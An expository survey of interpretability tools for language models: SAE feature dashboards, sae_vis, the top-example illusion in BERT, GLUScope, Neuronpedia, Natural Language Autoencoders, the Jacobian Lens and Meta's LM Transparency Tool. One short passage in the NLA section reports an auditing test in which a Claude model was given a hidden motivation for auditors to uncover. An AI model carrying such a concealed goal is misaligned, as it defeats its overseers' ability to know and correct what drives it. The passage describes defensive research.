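Many of OpenAI's explanations may have failed because the neurons are polysemantic and no short description would fit them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) built pages around SAE features rather than neurons. They trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and published pages for the features of 90 of them. The SAE they discuss most, called A/1, has 4,096 features. Brian Chen built the interface with support from Shan Carter, replacing a much earlier version by Trenton Bricken. Most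 later dashboards have the same panels as Chen's.

The top examples come from the same search as Neuroscope's, with the SAE's encoder as an added step. The model processes each passage up to the MLP layer, the encoder turns that layer's activations into feature activations, and the program keeps the passages with the highest values. An orange background marks the tokens on which the feature is active.

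Examples from weaker activations appear below them. Bricken and colleagues divide the range from zero to the feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and draw passages at random from each. OpenAI's ranges instead split the activations by rank. Suppose a feature has a maximum of 10 and is active on 10,000 tokens, of which 9,000 have a value below 1. The bottom 50% by rank contains only values below 1, and the top 0.1% contains the ten strongest. Equal intervals guarantee some examples near 5, if such values exist, but don't show how common those values are.

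The activation histogram shows the feature's activation on the horizontal axis and the number of tokens at each level on the vertical axis. It leaves out tokens where the activation is zero, because their bar would dwarf the others. The share of tokens with activation above zero, called the feature's density, is usually far below 1%.

The next panel lists the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. A model's last step is to multiply the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. To estimate a feature's effect on them, Bricken and colleagues compute

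$$\text{logit weights of feature } i = d_i\, W_{down}\, \pi\, L\, W_{unembed}$$

- $d_i$ is the feature's direction, its column in the decoder. It has 512 entries, one for each neuron.
- $W_{down}$ is the MLP's output matrix, which converts neuron activations into a change in the residual stream.
- $\pi$ and $L$ approximate the model's final rescaling step (layer normalisation): $\pi$ removes the mean and $L$ adjusts the scale of each entry.
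- $W_{unembed}$ is the unembedding matrix.

For an SAE trained on the residual stream, $W_{down}$ drops out, and the calculation is essentially the decoder direction times the unembedding matrix. Suppose the residual stream had two entries and a duck feature had the direction $(2, -1)$. If the unembedding columns for "quack", "the" and "moo" were $(1, 0)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$, the dot products would be 2, 0 and −1. An activation of 3 would then raise the logit of "quack" by 6, leave that of "the" unchanged and lower that of "moo" by 3. Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's weights to make their median zero, which does not affect the probabilities because it changes every logit by the same amount.

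This calculation uses no text, so it takes little compute, but it can overstate what a feature does. The weights may be too small to matter, or the feature may be active only where other features make the promoted tokens extremely unlikely. The approximation of the rescaling step may also be poor. In a model with many layers, later layers can also use the feature in ways that the direct route to the output doesn't show.

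The program checks the estimate on real passages by ablating the feature, which means switching it off. It runs a passage through the model up to the MLP layer, subtracts $f_i(x)\,d_i$ (the feature's activation times its direction) at every token, and then runs the rest of the model. It underlines each token in blue if removing the feature made the prediction of that token worse, and in red if removing it made the prediction better. If one token has an orange background and the next has a blue underline, the feature was active on the first and helped the model predict the second.

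### Reading the Arabic-script feature

Feature A/1/3450 is one of four that Bricken and colleagues examine closely. They acknowledge that they chose features that are easy to check. A program can recognise Arabic letters but not, for example, text about fantasy games.

The examples that activate the feature most strongly are all in Arabic script, which is used for Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and other languages. The model splits many Arabic letters into two tokens, and the feature is typically active only on the second.

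The Arabic script feature is less specific in its weaker examples. Bricken and colleagues coloured its activation histogram by how likely each token was to be Arabic script. Such tokens make up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. This share is 98% above an activation of 5 but only 25% where the feature is barely active, so a user who saw only the top examples would miss how often weak activations fall on other text. Bricken and colleagues argue that the weak range matters less because, in a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits grows roughly in proportion to its activation. When they weight each token by its activation, most of the total comes from Arabic text.

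The logit weights form a large peak around zero and a small one far to the right. The tokens in the small peak are Arabic letters and the first halves of letters split into two tokens. Consistent with this, ablating the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better at predicting the full stop, since Arabic shares some punctuation with other scripts. The effects are similar but smaller in passages where the feature is about half as active. In a last test, the model continued a prompt of the numbers from 1 to 10 with the feature fixed at its highest observed value. In experiments of this kind, the generated text matched the interpretation of the feature.

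The panels cannot show where the feature should be active but isn't. In a random sample of Arabic text, the feature was inactive on all five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the". A different feature, A/1/3134, was active at exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues found this with a second interface, which covers 25 texts and starts from a text instead of a feature, listing every feature active on each token.

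No neuron's page would have revealed this Arabic-script feature. A search of the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons found only one example in Arabic script, on the page of a neuron whose other examples were 18 English passages and one in Cyrillic. The neuron whose activations follow the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second transformer, which had the same training data but a different random initialization, learned a matching feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

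### sae_vis: the dashboard as open code

Anthropic published its pages as finished results, but researchers with their own SAEs needed a program to make similar ones. Callum McDougall wrote one, a library called sae_vis. In *SAE Visualizer*, McDougall (2024) says he designed it to replicate Anthropic's visualizations. The library offers both ways of exploring the data.

The feature-centred view is the dashboard described above, with a menu for moving between features. It shows what each feature responds to. In the prompt-centred view, the user supplies a text, picks a token and chooses a metric, and the library lists the features that score highest on that token. This shows which features matter at that point in the text, as Anthropic's second interface had done for its 25 fixed texts. The choice of metric affects which features appear. Ranking by raw activation, for example, would favour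 features with large values everywhere, even if removing them barely changed the prediction.

Later versions of sae_vis added support for SAEs trained on the output of attention heads and a table of correlations between features. When the user points at a token, they also show how much ablation changes the correct token's probability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the library instead of writing its own, and Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, used it to generate its dashboards. McDougall no longer actively maintains sae_vis and recommends SAELens, a larger library for working with SAEs that includes a modified copy of it.

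### Why top examples mislead

All these pages begin with top-activating examples, although a well-known objection to such examples was published before any of the pages existed. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four datasets through BERT. For each neuron they studied, they collected the sentences from each dataset that activated it most, and annotators, working blind, looked for a common pattern in each set.

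The annotators often found a pattern, but it depended on the dataset. In a set of trivia questions, one neuron's top sentences were about song lyrics. In Wikipedia, they described historical events or began with dates, and in books, they described someone taking an object out of a container. Anyone who had used only one dataset would have reached a clear, well-supported but wrong conclusion about the neuron. On average, the annotators found 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

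The same thing happened with combinations of neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues also collected top sentences for random directions in BERT's activations, and these were as easy to interpret as the neurons' sentences. This result is more damaging for dashboards, because if a random direction can produce a readable page, a readable page is weak evidence that a neuron or feature is meaningful. SAE features are also directions, so their dashboards have the same problem.

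They propose three causes:

- Common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English, so each shows a different part of what a neuron responds to.
- BERT gives related sentences similar vectors. The sentences farthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be close to each other, and so to resemble each other.
- People make mistakes. The annotators did not always agree on whether a set had a pattern, or which one.

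Nanda knew of the experiment when he built Neuroscope, and suggested that using a model's own training data partly solves the problem. It helps with the first cause, but BERT was trained on both Wikipedia and books, and the neuron in the example behaves differently on each. If a page pooled the two, whichever kind of sentence produced slightly higher activations could fill all 20 places, and the page would show none of the other. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) likewise relies on the variety of the Pile, and notes that its top examples for each neuron came from at least two of the Pile's component collections. It leaves lower activations to future work.

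### How far sampling answers the objection

Bricken and colleagues included the weaker examples to address this problem, which they considered a flaw in their own earlier work. They write that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until one examines the lower part of their activation range.

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. His scores, out of 14, combined his confidence in an interpretation, its specificity, and how well it fit the examples and promoted tokens. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not even form a guess. Automated scoring also favored features. Claude, Anthropic's language model, predicted activations from written explanations significantly better for features than for neurons. Given an explanation and a possible output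 token, it also judged correctly whether the token was promoted 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The activation test used passages from across the whole range, so success required more than telling a strong activation from zero. For a rarely active feature, OpenAI's mixture of top and random passages tests little more than that distinction.

Features still fitted their interpretations less well at low activations, and Bricken and colleagues concede that some polysemanticity may go undetected there. A few random examples can also miss a less common meaning. If 5% of the tokens in an interval belong to a second, unrelated theme, ten random examples will include none of them about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

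Sampling from each interval can only show passages that are in the dataset. To see how a feature responds to other text, a user has to run that text through the model, which Neuronpedia later made possible on the feature's own page.

The panels that show effects better address the result about random directions. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on the model's output, so nothing in its training would make a feature that responds to Arabic also promote Arabic letters. If a feature does both, that is evidence the model uses it. As a control, Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the model's weights at random and trained a new SAE on the result. Some of its features responded to single tokens, such as "file", but they could make little sense of the others. The readable pages of the original SAE must therefore depend partly on what the model had learned.

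People can still misread a dashboard, and the makers of dashboards tested for this less. OpenAI paid contractors to write and score explanations, which gave it a human baseline for GPT-4. Anthropic invited colleagues to explore the features at what it called a "Feature Party". Neither company reports a study of whether people who use the pages reach correct conclusions.

### GLUScope: four kinds of activation

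All of these dashboards treat an activation as one number, where higher means more. That suits GPT-2, but many current models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, have gated neurons, each of which multiplies two numbers together. In OLMo, a neuron adds the vector

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\;(w_{in} \cdot x)\;w_{out}$$

to the residual stream, where $x$ is the incoming vector and $w_{gate}$, $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ are learned weights. The function $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ stays close to $z$ for large positive values and never falls below about −0.28. Either factor can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations of signs, and two of these yield a positive activation for different reasons.

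Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to show the four combinations separately. They ran OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public, on about 20 million tokens, which took five days on one graphics processor. Each page has a table of how often each combination occurs and how large the values get, followed by the 16 strongest examples for each combination, in which CircuitsVis colours the tokens. They published pages for only a few neurons, reasoning that nobody can look at them all, but released the activation data for every neuron so that anyone can produce another page in under a minute.

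Their first usage example uses the data for all neurons and doesn't require opening any neuron's page. It compares how often a neuron's gate value is positive with how closely its input weights $w_{in}$ point in the same direction as its output weights $w_{out}$. The two have a strong negative correlation, so neurons whose input and output weights are more closely aligned tend to have a positive gate value less often.

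The second example concerns one neuron in the last layer, 31.9634. Its output weights nearly match the model's vector for "again", while its gate and input weights both point the opposite way. Because those two are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the two factors to have the same sign, and the activation to be positive, most of the time. The page showed otherwise:

| Gate | Input | Activation | What the strongest examples have in common |
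|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Positive, up to 3.48 | No obvious pattern |
| + | − | Negative, down to −5.12; 67.7% of cases | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| − | + | Negative | No obvious pattern |
| − | − | Positive, up to 1.58; 17.3% of cases | "Again" is the next word or a plausible one, as after "once" |

The last row makes sense given the weights. When the residual stream already points towards "again", both factors are negative, their product is positive, and the neuron pushes "again" up further. A page like Neuroscope's would not have shown this. Swish never falls below −0.28, so these activations stay small, and a list of the highest activations would have contained only examples from the first row, which have no obvious pattern.

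Both examples are demonstrations by GLUScope's makers, who had found these results with an earlier version of the tool. GLUScope also still has part of the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues identified, because it shows only the strongest activations within each combination and doesn't sample the weaker ones. It cannot directly handle mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's, which send each token through only some of their MLP units.

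## Neuronpedia: a shared public site for features

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. He wanted it to become a Wikipedia for neurons, because he hoped a large enough crowd could look at every neuron in a model, which no single researcher can do. The crowd never grew that large, but the site became a public library of feature dashboards where visitors can also run experiments on the models.

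### A guessing game for neurons

Lin built the first version, a game, in three weeks, using OpenAI's explanation code and Nanda's Neuroscope. Players saw one neuron of GPT-2 small at a time, with the passages that activated it most. They could vote for an existing explanation or write their own, which the site scored with OpenAI's method. Each score cost Lin about $0.24 of his own money, so he limited players to three new explanations a day, but soon raised the limit to ten. He imagined millions of people playing daily, as they do with Wordle.

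He had also listed ways the project could fail, including that neurons might be the wrong unit to explain. Several commenters on his announcement agreed. One had been shown a neuron with the automated explanation "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings", which didn't fit the passages, but he couldn't think of a better one. He argued that two neurons may respond to similar text but do different jobs, and that nobody can tell them apart without seeing what each reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. Nanda thought the problem of polysemantic neurons was close to insurmountable, though not fatal to the site, and suggested a button for marking a neuron as a polysemantic mess.

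Another player proposed listing a neuron's meanings separately, for example "the letter c in the middle of a word" and "names of towns near Berlin". Lin saw drawbacks to both combined and separate explanations. A single explanation covering five meanings is unwieldy, and players could resubmit it with the meanings reordered. Separate explanations would compete for votes even if all were right. Other players worried that seeing earlier answers would bias their own.

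Lin later added about 3,000 SAE features from three outside researchers and turned the game into a pixel-art role-playing game with a shop and leaderboards. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that half of these scored higher than GPT-4's.

That result is weaker than it appears because the score did not reliably measure the quality of an explanation. Lin had noticed that if a neuron's top passages contained "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" often outscored the better one, "cat with a color before it". Huang and colleagues also showed that a high score did not guarantee an accurate explanation. Lin ended the game in early 2024 because it was "catering to one facet of a specific research question".

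### A library for SAE researchers

The site's new direction came from Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small. In *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* (March 2024), Lin and Bloom offered to do the engineering work that slowed SAE researchers down: producing dashboards, storing them, labelling features and putting the results online. They modelled the site on the large databases of genes and proteins that biologists share. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first year.

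To the sae_vis dashboards, Neuronpedia added a database and servers that run the models, so a visitor can do more than read a finished page:

| Function | Question it answers | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent links | Are we discussing the same feature? | Each feature's address combines the model, the SAE and the feature's number |
| Testing on new text | Does the feature respond to text that isn't among its examples? | The server runs the user's sentence through the model and SAE and shows the activation on each token |
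| Search by explanation | Is there a feature for this idea? | The site looks for explanations close in meaning to the query |
| Search by prompt | Which features are active on this text? | The server runs the text and ranks the features, with filters for layers and tokens |
| Steering | What does the model write if this feature is stronger or weaker? | The server changes the activations while the model generates text |
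| Lists and comments | Which features belong together, and what do others make of them? | Users save features to a list that they can share and discuss |
| Programming interface (API) | Can I do this for many features at once? | A program requests the same data and functions as the website |

Search by explanation depends on the automated explanations, so a feature with a wrong one is hard to find. In 2024, Lin and Bloom wrote that these explanations were "not currently amazing". Search by prompt doesn't use them, but the user must already have a text that activates the feature. It also ranks features by how strongly they activate, which, as with sae_vis, can differ from how much they affect the prediction.

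Steering tests that effect. In its simplest form, the server replaces an activation vector $x$ with

$$x' = x + s\,d$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction and $s$ is a strength that the user sets. A negative $s$ pushes the model away from the feature. If a strong push towards a cat feature makes the model write about cats, the direction can influence the output. Whether the model relies on it at ordinary strengths is a separate question, because a large $s$ may take the activations far outside their normal range.

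Lin and Bloom also offered a map that placed similar features close together, using UMAP, a method for plotting long vectors as points in two dimensions. Users could explore a region of the map and save what they found as a list. By November 2026, Neuronpedia's front page emphasized search and direct links instead, which suit visitors who arrive with a question.

### Testing the Star Wars feature

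Lin and Bloom demonstrated the text test on feature 21474 from Bloom's SAE for layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The SAE has 24,576 features and takes the residual stream entering that layer as its input. The feature's page on Neuronpedia draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, or about 3.1 million tokens. The feature has a density of 0.130%, which would mean it activates on about 4,100 tokens in a sample of that size.

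The output tokens that the feature promotes most make its subject fairly clear. They start with "Skywalker" (1.17), "Awakens" (0.96), "Vader" (0.95) and "Kenobi" (0.94), and include "Trooper", "Solo" and "lightsaber". The tokens it suppresses most, such as "Vog" and "iard", have no obvious theme, and their weights are smaller, at most 0.67 in magnitude.

Two language models wrote explanations for the page. GPT-3.5 Turbo's covers characters and elements from the Star Wars universe, whereas GPT-4o mini's covers only the Jedi and related characters or concepts. "Trooper" and "Solo" fit the broader explanation better, but they are tokens the feature promotes, and the feature may respond to a narrower set of words.

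Lin and Bloom typed in a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and the feature was active on both names. This supports the guess that the feature is about Star Wars, but it doesn't help choose between the explanations, because Obi-Wan is a Jedi and Palpatine is the Jedi's chief enemy. A sentence about stormtroopers on the Death Star would be more useful, because the narrower explanation would look better if the feature stayed inactive. A sentence about *Star Trek* could show that both explanations are too narrow. The text box makes such tests quick, but the user has to think of them. Lin and Bloom called this kind of testing "a weak form of red teaming", which means trying to prove an explanation wrong.

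The same SAE has at least one more Star Wars feature, number 1778. Its Neuronpedia page has one explanation about names and film titles from the Star Wars universe and another about popular films in general. It would be easy to test these explanations with a sentence about *The Godfather*, which should activate the feature only if the second is right.

The error in a third example can be caught without running any text. Feature 14057 belongs to the SAE for layer 0, and one of the explanations on its Neuronpedia page is "references to 'Jedi' in the context of Star Wars, particularly 'Return of the Jedi'". This SAE reads the residual stream before the first layer, before any attention head has moved information between tokens. The explanation describes the passages the feature was found in, but each vector contains only the token and its position, so the feature cannot distinguish the film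 title from any other mention of "Jedi".

### Building quickly and expecting to discard

Lin and Bloom called their strategy "Iterate Very Quickly". They admitted that "we don't know exactly what the most useful functionalities for researchers will be", and that nobody else did either. They planned to collect feedback, release tools quickly and drop those that didn't work. They would count a tool as a success even if it was useful only until researchers had settled a particular hypothesis.

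There is a good case for working this way in such a young field. A task analysis of Neuronpedia's users in 2023 would have described people labelling neurons, and within a year many researchers had moved on to SAEs. Releasing the game probably taught Lin more about its limits than interviewing its players would have. Bloom was also a user. In 2024 he and Lin did an informal task analysis, based mostly on the experience of the people building the site, by listing their hunches about what researchers would need next. The list included circuit analysis and benchmarks for SAEs, and the site now has tools for both.

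Researchers' tasks change more slowly than their methods. The goals that Strobelt and colleagues set for LSTMVis apply just as well to SAE features. A written list of goals also gives a team a standard for judging a failed prototype. Without one, the team will find it harder to tell whether an unpopular tool is badly designed or just unknown, and feedback comes mainly from people keen enough to write in.

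The tools on Neuronpedia also depend heavily on what research groups publish. According to the *Introduction* to Neuronpedia's documentation, when a group releases new work, the team adds it to the site so that anyone can use it right away. Of the nine featured releases on the November 2026 front page, five came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Anthropic also helps to fund the site. Neuronpedia therefore makes new methods available quickly, but a need that no research group is working on could easily go unmet.

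Lin and Bloom wanted the site to help researchers compare SAEs, but an outside developer, Melissa Wessel, built a tool for viewing two features side by side. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, show it comparing a feature of a base model with one from the same model's chat version. The site lacked such a tool until 2026, which is a weakness of the method, although Wessel could build one because the site's data was open to her.

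### Open code, and a return to neurons

Lin released the site's code and data on 31 March 2025. Researchers can now run a private copy with their own models or add functions for everyone. Before the release, the database structure had been changing from week to week, so his team put most major changes on hold for two months while they tidied and documented the code. He also acknowledged that his team's limited engineering time had held up collaborations.

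The 2025 release contained more than 4 terabytes of data for 11 models, including over 60 million features and concepts. In November 2026, the front page advertised more than 5 terabytes and a search covering over 50 million vectors. The lower count doesn't necessarily mean the collection has shrunk, since it includes only searchable vectors.

Most of the 2026 additions are for things other than SAE features, as the list of posts in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site's blog, shows:

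| Month in 2026 | Main additions |
|---|---|
| January | Assistant Axis, for watching a chat model drift away from its assistant persona |
| April | Attribution graphs that include attention; a viewer for weight-sparse transformers |
| May | Natural Language Autoencoders |
| June | HeadVis, for attention heads |
| July | Jacobian Lens |
| August | interp-engine, software for running the models |
| October | An improved Jacobian Lens; Drift Calibrator, made with the MIT Media Lab |
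| November | MLP neurons for nine models; ICA Lens |

The November release returned the site to its original subject, neurons, with pages for 8.6 million of them. They come from nine models according to the front page, or ten according to the documentation. The release includes 1.3 million explanations from the community, enough to cover at most 15% of the neurons.

The objection players raised in 2023 continues to apply to these pages. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that methods that write an explanation in one pass still struggle with polysemantic neurons. It proposes breaking a neuron's activations into simple components, grouping these into separate meanings, and repeatedly checking each explanation against the activations. This is close to the separate lists one of Lin's players asked for.

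ICA Lens, released at the same time, uses independent component analysis, an older statistical method, to look for better units without training an SAE. Along most random directions, a model's activations roughly follow a bell curve. *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* argues that activations along a direction that responds only to particular words, topics or constructions depart from that curve, so such directions can be found by the shape of their distributions.

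### A viewer for weight-sparse transformers

The commenter in 2023 wanted to see what a neuron reads and writes. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron is connected to every entry of the residual stream, so a drawing of its connections would be unreadable. OpenAI trained a small model on Python code with most of the model's weights fixed at zero, so each neuron has few connections.

Lin and colleagues worked with OpenAI to build a viewer for this model. The selected MLP neuron is in the middle. Vertical lines running into it represent the residual stream entries, or channels, that it reads, and lines leaving the bottom of the MLP represent other channels. Neurons that write to or read from these channels appear at the sides with automated explanations, and hovering over a neuron or channel shows its details. Users can follow a connection from one labelled neuron to the next.

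The dashboards also needed changes because negative activations in this model carry meaning, as positive ones do. The page shows the strongest negative and positive examples side by side and gives each set its own explanation. One neuron is most negative on `sorted`, a built-in Python function, and most positive on the keyword `for`. A page with only the highest activations would have left out the `sorted` examples. GLUScope addresses the same problem for gated neurons.

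The standard method for writing explanations produced labels such as "snippets of code", which applies to all of the model's input. A new version written for Python produced more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". Lin and colleagues also had to simplify the Python dataset, because the comments and variable names in ordinary code contain words that were not in the model's training data.

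The viewer covers only the MLP layers, and Lin and colleagues warn that the work isn't fully validated. It also depends on a model trained to have few connections, so it doesn't solve the commenter's problem for GPT-2. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim went further with the same model in Weightpedia, a site about individual weights. They set a weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change on many samples. They want to understand a weight well enough to write a short program that predicts when it matters.

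### Natural Language Autoencoders

SAE features still need explanations, whereas a Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) rewrites an activation vector directly as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes three copies of a language model:

1. The target model, which stays unchanged, processes a text and produces an activation vector $h$.
2. The activation verbalizer receives $h$ and writes an explanation.
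3. The activation reconstructor receives only the explanation and produces a vector $\hat{h}$.

Anthropic trains the verbalizer and reconstructor together to make $\hat{h}$ as similar to $h$ as possible. The idea is that if another model can rebuild the vector from an explanation, the explanation must contain much of the information in the vector.

An explanation can, however, contain a false detail and still lead to a good reconstruction. In one of Anthropic's examples, the NLA produced an explanation that wrongly placed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in the text. A reader can catch this kind of mistake by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

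The best evidence that the method is useful comes from a test in which Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motivation. Auditors without access to the data used to implant the motivation identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The test did not include the open models on Neuronpedia.

Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers two open models, Llama 3.3 70B at layer 53 and Gemma 3 27B at layer 41. A visitor loads a prepared scenario or starts a chat, selects tokens, and reads an explanation for each one. The scenarios include planning a rhyme and identifying an animal in several steps. The page displays a warning below the explanations that they may be wrong.

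Visitors can also edit the model's side of the chat. In an example from *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), the user changes the model's answer from "cat" to "dog" and asks for an explanation at the new word. Bloom had requested this function, and the team added it within days of the launch. The API allows 120 requests an hour with up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens an hour. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes hundreds of tokens for every vector it explains, so explaining a long transcript takes a lot of compute.

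### The Jacobian Lens

The Jacobian Lens, also from Anthropic, lists single words instead of writing sentences. It improves on the older logit lens, which multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix as if the model ended there. The logit lens works poorly when the later layers would have changed the vector a lot.

The Jacobian Lens makes an average correction for those layers. *jspace-lenses*, an independent replication, gives the formulas, here in slightly tidier notation:

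$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\big)$$

- $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$.
- $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the vector after the last layer, at the same token or a later one.
- The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the final vector changes when an entry of the earlier vector changes slightly.
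- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and pairs of tokens. The replication used 1,000 prompts.
- $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's final rescaling step.

Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and a middle layer represents "spider" as $(0, 1)$. If the unembedding vector for "spider" is $(1, 0)$, the logit lens computes a dot product of 0 and misses the word. If the later layers, on average, swap the two entries, then $J_\ell$ turns $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$, the dot product is 1, and "spider" rises in the list.

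Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* uses the example question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The Qwen model answers correctly without writing out any intermediate steps, and the lens ranks "spiders" first. Users can also swap one concept for another at chosen layers to check whether the model uses the original concept. If it does, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer from eight to six. In small models, swapping at too many layers easily makes the intervention too strong. By July 2026 the site offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B.

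Outside researchers have started to find the method's limits. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* points out that it can find only concepts that correspond to a single token. That study found more interesting concepts in Qwen, many of them as Chinese tokens, which carry more meaning per character than English ones. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the lens lost every comparison on models of 124 to 255 million parameters. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the failure may not extend to the ones on Neuronpedia. The replication study also warns that a lens can do well on some scores just by predicting common tokens, such as commas.

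### Do they replace dashboards?

So far, NLAs and the Jacobian Lens supplement dashboards, because they show what a model may be representing at one token of one text, whereas a dashboard shows what one feature responds to across a dataset. Someone puzzled by a particular answer can start with an NLA, but its explanation doesn't include a histogram or examples from other texts. It also doesn't identify a reusable unit that another researcher could look up by number.

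Lin and Chanin also used NLAs to label features. They gave the verbalizer an SAE feature's direction in place of an activation vector, and it sometimes wrote a reasonable explanation of the feature. They don't know why this works and recommend taking it with "a massive block of salt". If the method became reliable, it would save money, since the verbalizer is cheaper to run than the strongest commercial models.

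Lin and Chanin also tried using NLAs to score existing explanations. When they turned an explanation into a vector with the reconstructor and compared it with the feature's direction, the scores were almost always very bad. It worked better to have the verbalizer explain the feature and then compare the meanings of the two explanations. NLAs could at most replace the dashboard's automated explanation and its score, and a user would still need the examples to check the explanation. In the same post, Lin and Chanin announced SAEs for eight more models.

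### Evidence of use

Research groups value the site as a place to publish. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the release of its tools for attribution graphs, directed readers to an interface hosted by Neuronpedia. The developers of circuit-tracer, the library behind those graphs, chose the site to reach people without technical experience or powerful computers. Anthropic used the site again for NLAs, and Google DeepMind used it for both of its Gemma Scope collections of SAEs.

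Wessel's comparison tool and Michael Kenney's circuit-motifs both build on Neuronpedia's data. Circuit-motifs loads graphs in the site's format and searches them for recurring patterns of connections, a technique from systems biology. Bloom used shared lists of features in his published research.

It is harder to say how much the site helps people understand models. Lin's posts give figures for models, features and explanations but not for visitors, whereas Strobelt and colleagues counted visits to LSTMVis. The posts also describe no test of whether users interpret a feature correctly. *Jacobian Lens*, the Hugging Face page that offers Neuronpedia's downloadable lenses, doesn't track downloads.

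## Tools that start from one prompt: LM Transparency Tool, Transformer Debugger and Monitor

Neuronpedia can list the features that are active on a text, but many of them may have little to do with the word the model produced. In 2024 Meta, OpenAI and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, each released a tool that starts from one output and looks for the components that contributed to it. Users can investigate an answer without first choosing a head or neuron to study.

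### An information-flow graph for one token

Attention heads and neurons often perform their particular function on only a few kinds of text. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) call them "dormant" the rest of the time and argue for inspecting them only where they matter. Meta's LM Transparency Tool (LM-TT) therefore selects the parts of a model that were important for one prediction and draws them as a graph.

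The full graph would be too large to read. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and LM-TT represents the residual stream twice per layer, once after the attention heads and once after the MLP, so a 33-token text has 792 states. In each layer, every token can attend to itself and all earlier tokens, which gives 561 attention links per layer and 6,732 in the whole model.

LM-TT reduces this graph in four steps:

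1. The model processes the text once. The tool stores the residual stream, the attention weights, the neuron activations and what each head copied from each token.
2. The user picks a token position, and the tool starts from the last residual stream state there, the one that produces the prediction.
3. That state is a sum of the previous state and whatever the latest block added. The tool scores how important each term was to the sum.
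4. It keeps the terms that score above a threshold, moves down to the states they came from, and repeats the scoring until it reaches the input tokens.

The scoring method comes from earlier work by two of the tool's developers, Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita. If a state $y$ is the sum of terms $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the importance of term $z_j$ is

$$\text{importance}_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1\big)$$

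Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and $p_j$ measures how much closer $z_j$ is to the final sum than the zero vector is.

Suppose the state $(4, 1)$ is the sum of three terms: $(3, 0)$ from the previous state, $(1, 2)$ from one earlier token and $(0, -1)$ from another. The entries of the state add up to 5. The three terms lie at distances of 2, 4 and 6 from the state, so their $p$ values are 3, 1 and 0, and their importances are 75%, 25% and 0%. The graph would leave out the third term, although without it the state would have been $(4, 2)$. The method gives more importance to terms closer to the result, so it can miss a component whose main effect is to cancel part of what other components add.

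The method also takes the attention weights as given. It can show that a head brought information from "nurse" to "She", but not what made the head attend to "nurse".

### What "100 times faster" compares

Tufanov and colleagues say their approach is about 100 times faster than typical alternatives based on activation patching. Nanda used patching in his John and Mary experiment when he replaced activations from one sentence with those from another. According to Tufanov and colleagues, a researcher usually chooses a dataset and a measure of success, writes contrasting examples by hand, and then patches one element after another to find the important connections.

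Each patch requires another run of the model, so patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers separately at each of 33 tokens takes 5,148 runs. LM-TT needs one run, which also covers the predictions at every other position in the text. The speed advantage depends on how many elements the researcher would have patched.

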